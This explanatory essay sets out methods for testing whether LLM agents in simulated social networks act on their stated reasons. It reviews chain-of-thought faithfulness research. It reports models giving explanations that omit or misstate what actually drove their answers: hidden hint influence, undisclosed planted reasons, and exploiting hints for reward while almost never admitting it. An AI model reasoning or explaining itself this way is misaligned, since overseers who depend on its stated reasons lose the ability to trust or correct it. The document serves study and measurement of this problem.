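Agents mostly seem to ignore posts by leaving them out of their replies, so a database of likes and flags doesn't show whether an agent ignored a post or never saw it. Counting ignored posts requires logging every post that appears in each agent's feed and subtracting the ones that agent acted on.

MOSAIC's database has a table, feed_exposures, for recording which posts agents see. With it, a researcher could replace the nine recorded ignores with a count of all the posts agents saw and left alone. The log would also allow a stricter test of stated motives. If an agent explains its shares by writing "I always share health news", a researcher could use the log to count the health stories it saw but didn't share. The reasons attached to shares can't reveal this, because they cover only the posts the agent shared.

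The log doesn't contain reasons for the ignored posts. Researchers would have to ask the agent for them after it has chosen its actions, perhaps for a few random posts per feed. Asking about all 25 posts in a feed might change the agent's behaviour by making it consider posts it would otherwise have skipped. Many of the answers might also be made up, because an agent that skipped a post because it was low in the feed may still say that the topic didn't interest it.

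### Correcting for the program's errors

If a researcher knows how often a sentiment program makes mistakes, they can correct the observed share of positive reasons. The program's true-positive rate is the share of positive reasons that it labels as positive. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other reasons that it wrongly labels as positive. The observed share is a mixture of the two:

observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

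Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The table applies this to the 13.5% of flags with positive reasons. Nobody has published error rates for these labels, so the rates here are invented. The true-positive rate is 95% throughout.

| False-positive rate | Calculation | True share of positive reasons |
|---|---|---|
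| 2% | (13.5 − 2) / (95 − 2) | 12.4% |
| 7% | (13.5 − 7) / (95 − 7) | 7.4% |
| 12% | (13.5 − 12) / (95 − 12) | 1.8% |

With a false-positive rate of 12%, only about 20 of the 1,126 flags would have positive reasons. The program would label 152 reasons as positive, 19 correctly and 133 wrongly, even though it would be right about most reasons overall.

False positives matter this much because most reasons for flags aren't positive, so even a low false-positive rate mislabels many of them. Missed positives matter less. With the false-positive rate at 2%, lowering the true-positive rate from 95% to 80% moves the estimate only from 12.4% to 14.7%.

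Researchers have to estimate the error rates from hand-checked reasons for flags. A program's accuracy on film reviews is a poor guide, because reviews rarely express disapproval with words like "safe" and "protect". The sample also has to be fairly large. If people checked 100 reasons that weren't positive and found that the program had labelled two of them positive, the false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%, and the corrected share from 14% down to 7%. If the formula gives a negative number, the estimated error rates don't fit the data, and the researchers need to check more reasons.

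Even a perfect correction of this kind only fixes the program's errors in reading tone. It gives the share of flags with positive reasons, some of which, like the garlic flag, will not be mismatches. To estimate the share of mismatches, one can apply the same formula to a coder's "conflict" labels, using error rates from a sample in which people have judged stance and motive themselves.

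## Following a decision from reasoning to conclusion to action

When a coder has to infer an agent's decision from its prose, the coder's mistakes can look like the agent's. Researchers can avoid some of this by having the agent write its conclusion separately. That splits the comparison into two steps:

- *Inference*: does the conclusion follow from the reasoning?
- *Execution*: does the agent do what it concluded?

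Suppose an agent writes that the garlic post is false and dangerous, and that it reports dangerous falsehoods. If it then concludes "I'll scroll past" and does so, the failure is in inference. If it concludes "I'll flag this" but likes the post, the failure is in execution. Both are mismatches between reason and action, but they need different fixes. An execution failure may be as simple as a wrong post number in the agent's reply, while an inference failure means that the reasoning is a poor guide to the decision.

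MOSAIC's format can't separate the two, because its agents don't state a conclusion. The most direct attempt to separate them comes from poker.

### Poker as a test case

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their play. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten were weak cards and that it should fold (give up the hand), but then it raised the bet. Another language model scored how consistent each model's actions were with its reasoning, from 0 to 2, using 20 samples of reasoning per model. The averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, compared with 2 for reasoning written in the style of a professional. A model would average 1.85 if it lost one point on three of its 20 replies. The score doesn't show whether a reply lost points because the conclusion didn't follow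 from the reasoning or because the action didn't follow from the conclusion.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a preprint from June, measured the two steps separately. Poker is convenient for this because a program can calculate a reasonable action for every decision, using two numbers. *Equity* is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average. *Pot odds* are the cost of staying in the hand, divided by the size of the pot after paying it. If the pot is *P*, calling (matching the bet) costs *c*, and the player's equity is *e*, then calling makes money on average when

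*e* × *P* > (1 − *e*) × *c*, which is the same as *e* > *c* / (*P* + *c*).

With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/25 = 0.4, so a player needs equity above 40%.

Wang's program estimates equity by dealing the unseen cards at random 500 times. The *reference action* is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. Wang presents this rule as a fixed point of comparison, not as optimal play, and it is crude. When nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, so the reference action is to raise with any hand that has more than 5% equity. The random dealing can also put the equity estimate off by about 0.04 in either direction, while the range for calling is only 0.05 wide.

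Three models played 200 hands each: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes a long draft before it answers. The same model filled all four seats at a table, with a different prompt for each seat. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a decision tag such as "DECISION: raise", then the action in JSON.

In separate runs, Haiku and DeepSeek had to write out their reasoning in four labelled lines before the JSON: their equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision tag. Wang could then check each line against the others.

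### Two ways to read a conclusion

Wang used two programs to compare the agents' conclusions with their actions. One searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. The other read the decision tag. The table shows how often each program found a contradiction, with 95% intervals, and how many replies it could read.

| Model | Contradictions, phrase search | Replies read | Contradictions, decision tag | Replies read |
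|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (20.7–33.1%) | 51% | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6%) | 76% | 1.8% (0.9–3.5%) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | only 3 replies | 0.7% | 1.4% (0.9–2.2%) | 62% |

Haiku and Gemini ignored their own conclusions about a quarter of the time when measured by the phrase search, but almost never when measured by the tags. Wang attributes the difference to the phrase search, which misreads conclusions when an agent mentions several options. For example, an agent that writes "I should raise. With a worse hand, it would be best to call" has decided to raise, but the search picks "best to call" because it is the last matching phrase.

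The Gemini figures support this explanation, because both seem to come from the same 441 replies. The phrase search found about 74 contradictions in the roughly 335 replies it could read, but only 8 of all 441 actions contradicted the tag. So in at least 66 of the 74 cases, the agent's action matched its tag.

Most of the 66 are probably misreadings, but in some, the prose may have favoured a call before the agent wrote "DECISION: raise". Those would be failures of inference, which the execution figure leaves out even though the agent still made them. Finding out how many there are would require reading the replies, which Wang doesn't report doing.

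The Haiku comparison is harder to interpret because some of the drop could be due to a change of prompt. The widths of the intervals suggest that the 26.4% comes from about 200 replies to the step-by-step prompt, and the 0.7% from about 1,900 replies to the labelled-lines prompt.

DeepSeek's 1.4% leaves out the 38% of replies that had no tag, usually because the model ended its turn too early. When that happens, Wang's program plays a fallback action that the model didn't choose. Anyone who runs a simulated social network should also exclude these cases. Otherwise, the log will include actions that no agent chose, and any reasons attached to them will be irrelevant.

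Such reliable execution is unsurprising, because the tag comes just before the JSON and the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. The low figures show that agents act on their decisions in the game, but not that their reasoning led to those decisions.

A model may even settle on its choice long before it writes the tag. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. They cut its reasoning off at many points and made it pick a direction immediately. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly stated the choice, the forced pick had stopped changing before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A decision tag at the end of such reasoning would accurately record the choice, but it wouldn't show which part of the reasoning, if any, produced it.

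The poker results are another reason to be cautious about MOSAIC's finding that 13.5% of flags came with positive reasons. They show that a crude reading of prose can produce an apparent gap of that size between stated reasons and actions when there is almost none.

### Breaking a stated rule

Inference failed more often than execution. Haiku made 2,032 decisions with the labelled-lines prompt, and Wang could read 1,928 of the replies. Haiku chose the reference action in 62.1% of those, and the other 731 were errors. For both Haiku and DeepSeek, Wang classified the errors by cause when the reply had all four lines.

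| Cause of the error | Haiku (653 errors) | DeepSeek (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision breaks the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one reply that broke the rule, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It then wrote out the rule, under which any equity above 0.217 requires a raise. Haiku called instead, explaining that calling was profitable but its hand was too marginal against several opponents to justify raising.

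This is a failure of inference if the rule counts as the reasoning, because the decision doesn't follow from it. But the decision does follow from the explanation, which many poker players would accept. The prompt dictated the rule word for word, so Haiku was copying Wang's rule rather than reporting one of its own. Some of these cases may be a model overriding a crude instruction.

Haiku broke the rule in 218 of the sorted errors, or 11.3% of all the decisions Wang could read, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek. Wang argues that these checks don't depend on the reference action being right, because they only compare an agent's lines with one another. That is true of any single reply, but the totals do depend on the reference action, because the table includes only decisions that differed from it. A reply that broke the rule and also had a bad equity estimate seems to count as an estimation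 error. Counting every reply that breaks its own rule would be simpler and might give a higher total.

All but one of Haiku's 218 violations (99.5%) were cautious, meaning Haiku called, checked (stayed in without betting) or folded when the rule required a raise. Most were clear violations, with Haiku's stated equity averaging 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that a model that was merely bad at comparing numbers would err about equally in both directions.

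That argument assumes that Haiku had similar chances to err in both directions. If the rule usually calls for a raise, Haiku has more chances to be too cautious than too bold, and Wang doesn't report how often the rule called for each action. But unequal chances probably explain only part of the pattern, because they could produce a 99.5% split on their own only if the rule called for a raise almost every time.

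Wang then had two Haiku agents play 150 hands at the same table. One had the usual labelled-lines prompt, and the other had the same prompt plus an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, even with a weak-looking hand. The instruction cut violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%, as expected, since the reference action comes from the same rule. Haiku can therefore follow the rule more often than it normally does, and the measured gap depends partly on how firmly the prompt states the rule. Of the remaining violations, 96.4% were still cautious, which Wang takes as a sign of a strong default towards hedging.

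DeepSeek rarely broke the rule, but it may still have had the same tendency. About four-fifths of its larger errors in estimating equity were underestimates. A player who underestimates her hand and then follows the rule will play cautiously without contradicting herself. DeepSeek might also choose an action in its draft and then report numbers that fit. The underestimates could equally be ordinary mistakes, and the labelled lines would look the same either way.

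The maze experiment has simpler examples of a model's actions contradicting its answers. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues chose as illustrations, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These examples show that this can happen, but not how often it happens.

### Plans and messages in the persuasion testbed

In poker, an agent's decision is one word from a short list, plus the size of any raise. On a social network, much of an agent's influence comes from what it writes, and a message may carry out only part of the agent's plan for it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, from August 2026, lets us measure how closely messages follow plans, because its persuaders plan in one model call and act in the next.

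The testbed's 4,400 runs cover every combination of one or two persuaders, five networks of 18 to 42 agents, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 55 policy statements and two random seeds.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the persuaders' plans and messages with six persuasion techniques described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. These include *social proof*, which appeals to what other people think or do, and *commitment*, which appeals to what the audience has already said or done. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports that 72.7% of the techniques in a plan also appeared in the message that followed. Social proof dropped the most, from 84.8% of plans to 49.6% of messages, while commitment dropped from 90.2% to 74.7%. The persuaders didn't generally make up for the missing techniques with likes, reposts or follows.

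Some of this shortfall must come from the labels. Two people each checked all six labels on 50 messages and judged 87.3% of them correct. Suppose the classifier finds 87.3% of the techniques that are in a message and wrongly reports 12.7% of those that aren't. The formula that corrects sentiment labels for a program's errors then gives

(72.7 − 12.7) / (87.3 − 12.7) = 80.4%.

So the persuaders would have used about 80% of the techniques they planned. Nobody checked the labels on the plans. If those labels are wrong equally often, and 30% of messages contain a given technique that the plan didn't (an invented figure), the estimate rises to about 88%.

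But the correction could also go the other way. If the classifier tends to make the same mistake on a plan and its message, for example by labeling both as committed when neither is, the two will seem to agree more than they do. The checkers also saw the classifier's answer before judging it, which may have made them lenient. The 72.7% is therefore a rough figure, and a small difference from it in another study would mean little.

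The drop in social proof is too large for labelling errors alone to explain. The checkers judged 91% of those labels correct. If every plan with social proof had led to a message with social proof, a classifier with a 9% error rate would still have found it in about 79% of messages (0.848 × 0.91 + 0.152 × 0.09 = 0.785), but it found it in only 49.6%. For commitment, with an accuracy of 90%, the same calculation predicts 82%, and the observed figure was 74.7%, so labelling errors could account for about half of that drop.

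Leaving out a planned technique is also a milder failure than contradicting a decision tag. A persuader that planned to mention public support for a carbon tax but cited an economist instead still argued for the tax. A short message may not have room for everything in the plan. The 72.7% is compatible with Wang's execution figures of 98% or more because they measure different things.

The types of action persuaders take, such as posting, commenting or liking, are a poor check on whether they follow their plans. Two persuaders arguing for opposite sides differed by 14 to 27 percentage points in their use of some techniques, but by no more than 7 points in any type of action.

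Agents exposed to persuasion rarely said they had changed their minds. In the runs with one persuader, 53.4% of GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's side, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended up on that side. Yet only 0.18% of the messages from agents in the testbed stated a reversal, and 0.11% stated a hardening of the agent's view. Another 12.4% showed some softening.

One kind of figure counts agents and the other counts messages, and an agent needs to announce a change only once. But even if every agent wrote 20 messages, 0.18% of messages would correspond to fewer than 4% of agents. Many agents, though, had no reversal to announce. With one persuader, the personas start between neutral and strong agreement, so an agent can move a long way without switching sides. The prompts also don't ask agents to report changes of view. The agents' silence doesn't contradict their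 measured positions, but a researcher who read only the messages would miss most of the movement.

### Running the test on a feed

A social-media simulation can use Wang's method most easily for flags, because the truth of a post is a question of fact. It would need the following parts:

1. *A rule.* Before the agent sees any posts, it states when it flags a post as misinformation, for example "if I'm at least 70% sure that it's false".
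2. *An estimate.* For a given post, the agent writes the probability that the post is false, along with any other ground for reporting it, such as harassment.
3. *A decision tag.* The agent writes its decision and the number of the post, such as "DECISION: flag 14".
4. *The action*, in JSON.

The agent should write its own rule, because if the researcher dictates one, as Wang did, a violation may only mean that the persona disagrees with the researcher. The agent should write the rule before seeing the feed, since afterwards it can choose one that fits its decision. The tag needs a post number because a feed can hold 25 posts, and without the number, a flag on the wrong post would look like a change of mind.

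With a threshold of 70%, the garlic post could lead to any of these results:

| Estimate that the post is false | Decision tag | Action | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | flag | flag | nothing |
| 95% | none | none | inference |
| 95% | flag | like | execution |
| 20% | none | none | the estimate |

The last row is consistent, so a researcher can find the error only by knowing that the post is false. MOSAIC provides that knowledge for some posts, because about one in ten in Liu and colleagues' feeds is known misinformation from the database of NewsGuard, an organisation whose journalists track false news. A researcher can therefore check whether about 80% of the posts that agents call 80% likely to be false are actually false. This matters because an agent reluctant to flag posts could lower its estimates instead of breaking its rule, as DeepSeek may have done with its equity.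 The check doesn't work for posts that the agents write themselves unless someone labels them true or false.

Researchers should also calculate the violation rate separately for posts above and below the threshold. Suppose agents assess 1,000 posts and put 100 of them above it. If they break the rule 5% of the time in each group, they will fail to flag 5 posts and wrongly flag 45. Ninety percent of the violations would then be unjustified flags, even though the agents are equally likely to break the rule in either group. Dividing each count by the number of posts in its group (5 of 100 and 45 of 900) shows that the rates are the same.

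Asking for all these lines may change what the agents do, just as asking about ignored posts might. Wang acknowledges the same risk in poker, and the results offer slight evidence of it. Haiku chose the reference action 61.0% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 53.1% when it gave only an action. That gap is barely larger than chance would produce, and for the other two models it was one percentage point or less.

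A researcher could measure this effect by running the same feeds while asking agents for only the action, for a tag and an action, or for all the lines. If agents flag far more posts when they have to write every line, they are behaving differently in the test than in the ordinary simulation. Asking for the estimate in a separate call, as Okcu and colleagues did with their questions about the maze, would not affect the decision, but the answer might differ from whatever estimate the agent used when it decided.

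Even a successful version of this test would cover only part of what agents do on a social network. Poker players in Wang's experiment have one goal, winning chips, and their stacks reset after every hand. They don't make friends, persuade anyone or follow a group's norms. Flagging false news is similar enough to poker for the method to apply, but an agent can't calculate whether to like a friend's holiday photo. It might write "I like to support my friends" and scroll past, and a person would have to judge whether that breaks a rule or is just an exception.

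Wang hypothesizes that a tendency towards caution could also make different personas behave alike in a social simulation. The poker evidence for this is thin. Haiku chose the reference action 55.5% of the time with an aggressive persona and 53.1% without one, but neither figure measures how aggressively it played.

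## Testing whether the stated reason influenced the action

If a program chose each agent's action at random and the language model then explained it as the agent's own choice, nearly every reason would fit the action, but none would have influenced it. So the reasons could be invented even if they are perfectly consistent with the actions.

To test whether the stated reason influenced the action, a researcher has to change the agent's reasoning or its input and run the decision again. Changing the reasoning shows whether the action depends on it. Changing the input, such as the number of likes on a post, shows whether the likes affect the action and whether the agent mentions them in its stated reason.

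Researchers developed both tests for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers a question. Nearly all the experiments use exam questions or safety tests, not social-media feeds. The methods also apply to simulated users, but the percentages may differ.

### Changing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, most of them three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

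- *Truncation*: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer.
- *Mistakes*: another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the first model continued from there.
- *Paraphrase*: a model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question.
- *Filler*: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

Rewording hardly changed the model's accuracy, which suggests the exact phrasing didn't carry hidden information. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from extra computing time.

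The effects of truncation and mistakes varied widely between sets of questions. The table gives Lanham and colleagues' scores for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer, and a higher score means the answer changed more often.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
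| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra questions, the model's answer after its complete reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On the easy science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, probably because the model could already answer those questions without reasoning. Many decisions on a feed may be more like the easy science questions. For example, a model playing a keen cyclist needs little reasoning to decide to like a post about cycling.

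The stated reasoning may be accurate even if the answer doesn't change, because a model can write down the correct grounds for an answer it would have given anyway. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text may still leave out other factors that mattered. Lanham and colleagues couldn't independently observe the model's internal process, so they could only rule out particular ways the reasoning might be unfaithful.

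The same alterations would work in the persuasion testbed, where agents write a rationale before they act. For example, an agent whose persona opposes a carbon tax could receive the rationale of an agent whose persona supports it. If its messages then argue for the tax, the rationale strongly influences them, but if they still argue against it, the persona has more influence than the rationale.

The researcher needs to remove the proposed actions from the rationale so that the model can't copy them. Lanham and colleagues faced a similar problem because their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest again. The researcher also needs a control in which the model rewrites the rest after an unaltered beginning, since some answers will change merely because the model is writing again.

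### Planting a reason and asking about it later

A more recent experiment planted a reason and then asked the model to explain its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included an expected item, in this case Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted into the model's draft a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out. Some sentences gave a hateful reason (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) and others a mild one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

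| Model | Item left out, hateful reason | Planted reason disclosed | Item left out, mild reason | Planted reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The drafts strongly influenced the answers, but the models' later explanations often didn't mention this influence. A typical explanation was that other scientists had done more of their work in the 20th century.

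The disclosure rates are somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues put the follow-up question to every model that received a planted reason, including those that had listed Einstein anyway. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures of the mild reason came from lists that left Einstein out, its rate was about 63% (35.3/56.4), not 35%. With the same correction, every rate for the hateful reason is still below 20%.

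A planted hateful sentence is also an odd test of honesty, since the model never chose to write it. But the experiment suggests a risk in interviewing simulated users after a run, because the model may give a plausible new explanation even when its earlier draft contains the real one.

### Changing the input

The other type of test began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023, shortly before Lanham and colleagues' paper. They took difficult reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and added a cue that favoured one answer. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the cues included suggesting a wrong answer and reordering the multiple-choice options. The models' answers shifted towards the one the cue favoured, but their reasoning gave other reasons for choosing it.

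Wang points out that this result comes from controlled changes to the prompt, so the phrase search that exaggerated the gap in poker can't explain it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* is otherwise critical of this literature, but it accepts that the test refutes a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), whose results Young summarises in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen's team added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the answers that the hints changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.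 When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested the same types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal in a simulation that relies on stated reasons.

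Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the models' drafts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, although final answers are usually shorter and leave out many things. The reason in an agent's visible reply is more like the final answer than the draft, so it may omit influences that the draft mentions. Researchers who use reasoning models should therefore save the draft where the provider makes it available.

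All these experiments planted a cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the places swapped. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and the correct answer to the other is no.

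Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Its stated reason for the first answer was that the river is in India, which is in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina. Its stated reason for the second was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each reason fits its answer, and a reader who saw only one might accept it.

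Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that lean. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini for the agents in their simulation of news feeds.

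They leave the cause open. The model may prefer "no" before it produces an argument, or the order of the names may affect which facts it recalls. Their evidence for the first explanation includes signs of the preference in the model's internal state before the reasoning begins, but they call this evidence preliminary.

A researcher could adapt the swapped questions to a feed by showing an agent two posts, asking which one it would share and why, and then repeating the question with the posts in the opposite order. If the agent picks the top post both times and praises its content each time, it is probably responding to the post's position.

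### Popularity in a simulated feed

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) came closer to a feed test in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* They simulated Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, with 558 agents based on real users and 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. The agents ran on a small Qwen model. Whenever an agent became active, it saw how many likes and reshares each post had and could read, like, repost or quote posts.

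Peng and colleagues varied the number of posts an agent saw at once (*information load*), from about 7 to about 33, and the prompt's description of what users typically do (the *norm*). One version of the prompt described liking as the usual response, another described reposting that way, and a third omitted this information. Combining the loads and norms produced 12 conditions.

Both changes affected the agents' behaviour. Without a stated norm, the odds that an agent would engage with a post that had no earlier engagement were 73% lower at the highest load than at the lowest. Reposts made up less than 2% of predicted engagement without a stated norm, but when the prompt described reposting as typical, they made up 62% at the lowest load and 83% at the highest. Peng and colleagues assigned the conditions themselves, so they can attribute these differences to the load and the prompt.

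The effect of popularity is harder to interpret. Agents were much more likely to engage with posts that already had likes and reshares. In the condition with the lowest load and no stated norm, the fitted model estimates that the chance of engagement rises from about 6% for a post with no earlier engagement to about 86% when the popularity score (the logarithm of earlier engagement) increases by one. But the likes and reshares came from the agents themselves, so interesting posts collected more of them. The model doesn't adjust for the content of individual posts, so it can't show whether later agents engaged because a post was popular or because it was interesting.

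Peng and colleagues let the counts develop naturally, which was reasonable because they wanted to study how popularity leads to more popularity. But testing whether the displayed number changes an agent's decision requires assigning that number at random.

They report no stated reasons either. The only agent-written text they describe is the commentary in quote posts. A useful follow-up would have agents give a reason for each action and compare the reasons across conditions. If one sentence in the prompt makes agents repost instead of like, this comparison could show whether they explain that reposting is what people do on the platform or write about the post itself.

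### A paired test with 100 posts

A small experiment could randomly assign a cue and collect agents' stated reasons. Suppose a researcher saves 100 prompts from a simulation, each with a different agent and post, and makes two versions of each, one showing the post with 2 likes and the other with 2,000. The persona, memories and rest of the feed stay the same. The agent decides whether to like the post and gives a reason either way.

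It is best to replay saved prompts outside the running simulation, because one changed like inside it could alter other agents' feeds and affect later decisions. The numbers in the prompts should also be believable, since 2,000 likes would look strange in a prompt that gave the network's size as 161 agents.

Suppose the action differs between the versions in 25 of the 100 pairs, and a reason mentions popularity in 3 of those 25. (All results in this example are invented.) One might conclude that popularity changed 25 decisions and that the agents left it out of their reasons in 22 of them.

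But a model that generates text partly at random will sometimes change its decision even when the prompt stays the same. So the researcher runs the version with 2 likes a second time.

| Comparison | Pairs with different actions |
|---|---|
| 2 likes, then the same prompt again | 10 of 100 |
| 2 likes, then 2,000 likes | 25 of 100 |

The difference is 15 percentage points. Treating the two comparisons as independent samples gives a 95% interval of

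0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100),

or about 5 to 25 points. (They share a first run, so a more careful analysis would compare them post by post.) Popularity probably changed some of the decisions. If the repeat run had also produced 25 differences, there would be no sign that it had changed any, and the agents might have been right to leave it out of their reasons.

The number of decisions that popularity changed isn't exactly 15, because random variation can also hide an effect. Suppose that popularity reverses some decisions, and that chance reverses 10% of decisions in either version. A decision that popularity reversed will then look different 90% of the time, and the formula that corrects for a sentiment program's errors gives

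(25 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 18.75%.

On this assumption, popularity reversed about 19 decisions. Of the 25 visible differences, 17 are among those reversals and the other 8 are due to chance. Even if all three mentions of popularity came from the 17, about 14 agents left popularity out of their stated reason when it had changed their action.

The researcher can't tell which 14 without running both versions of each post many times. If an agent likes a post in 4 of 20 runs when it shows 2 likes and in 17 of 20 when it shows 2,000, popularity clearly affects that decision. Arcuschin and colleagues made a similar check on the eight models with the fewest unfaithful pairs by collecting many more responses per question. On average, 76% of those pairs still met their conditions for counting as unfaithful. The rest may have been partly due to chance.

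The direction of the changes can also show an effect, even without a repeat run. Suppose agents liked the post only in the 2,000-like version in 20 of the 25 pairs, and only in the 2-like version in the other 5. Chance alone should produce a roughly even split, and one at least this uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time. If the split were 13 to 12, popularity might still be attracting some agents and putting off others, but only the repeat run could distinguish that from noise.

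Setting the temperature to 0, as Young did, removes most of the randomness. A control is still needed, because any small edit could change a close decision. Comparing decisions on the same post with 2 likes and with 3 would show how often that happens. MOSAIC's agents run at a temperature of 1.0, so lowering it would also change the behaviour under study.

The reasons in the 75 unchanged pairs matter too. If 9 of them mention popularity, that is 12%, the same rate as 3 of the 25 changed pairs. Agents would then cite popularity equally often whether or not their action had changed, so citing it would be weak evidence that it affected the action. Unchanged cases are often the majority. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many also failed to mention the cue.

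### A false reason or an incomplete one

Suppose one of the 14 agents wrote, "I liked this because I love gardening." It didn't mention the post's 2,000 likes, but the topic may still have mattered, and the agent may have been less likely to like a popular post about cars. An explanation can't list everything that affected a decision, so one that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests based on hints confuse the two.

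One way to separate the two is to change the factor that the agent *did* cite. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind. It alters the factor that the model cited as decisive, puts the change in a new prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For the gardening post, the researcher would vary both the topic and the likes and run each combination many times. The table shows two possible sets of results, again invented.

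| Post | Liked, if the reason is incomplete | Liked, if the reason is false |
|---|---|---|
| gardening, 2 likes | 30% | 10% |
| gardening, 2,000 likes | 70% | 70% |
| cars, 2 likes | 5% | 10% |
| cars, 2,000 likes | 10% | 70% |

In the middle column, both the topic and the popularity affect the like, so the agent gave half of the explanation. In the last column, the topic makes no difference, so the love of gardening did not influence the like.

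Zaman and Srivastava also tested their argument on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But replacing that reasoning with dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, so the reasoning had affected the answer even without mentioning the hint.

The same thing could happen on a feed if an agent reasons before acting. Seeing 2,000 likes on a post might lead the model to write "This remedy seems well established", and that sentence might then lead it to share the post. The likes would have influenced the decision to share through the reasoning, without being mentioned in it.

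Their other argument is weaker. They sampled the reasoning many times and measured how often at least one sample mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this figure came close to 90% for one model within 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A simulation normally stores one reason per action, and at that rate the stored reason would omit the hint 87% of the time. For the two less conspicuous types of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

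### When measures disagree

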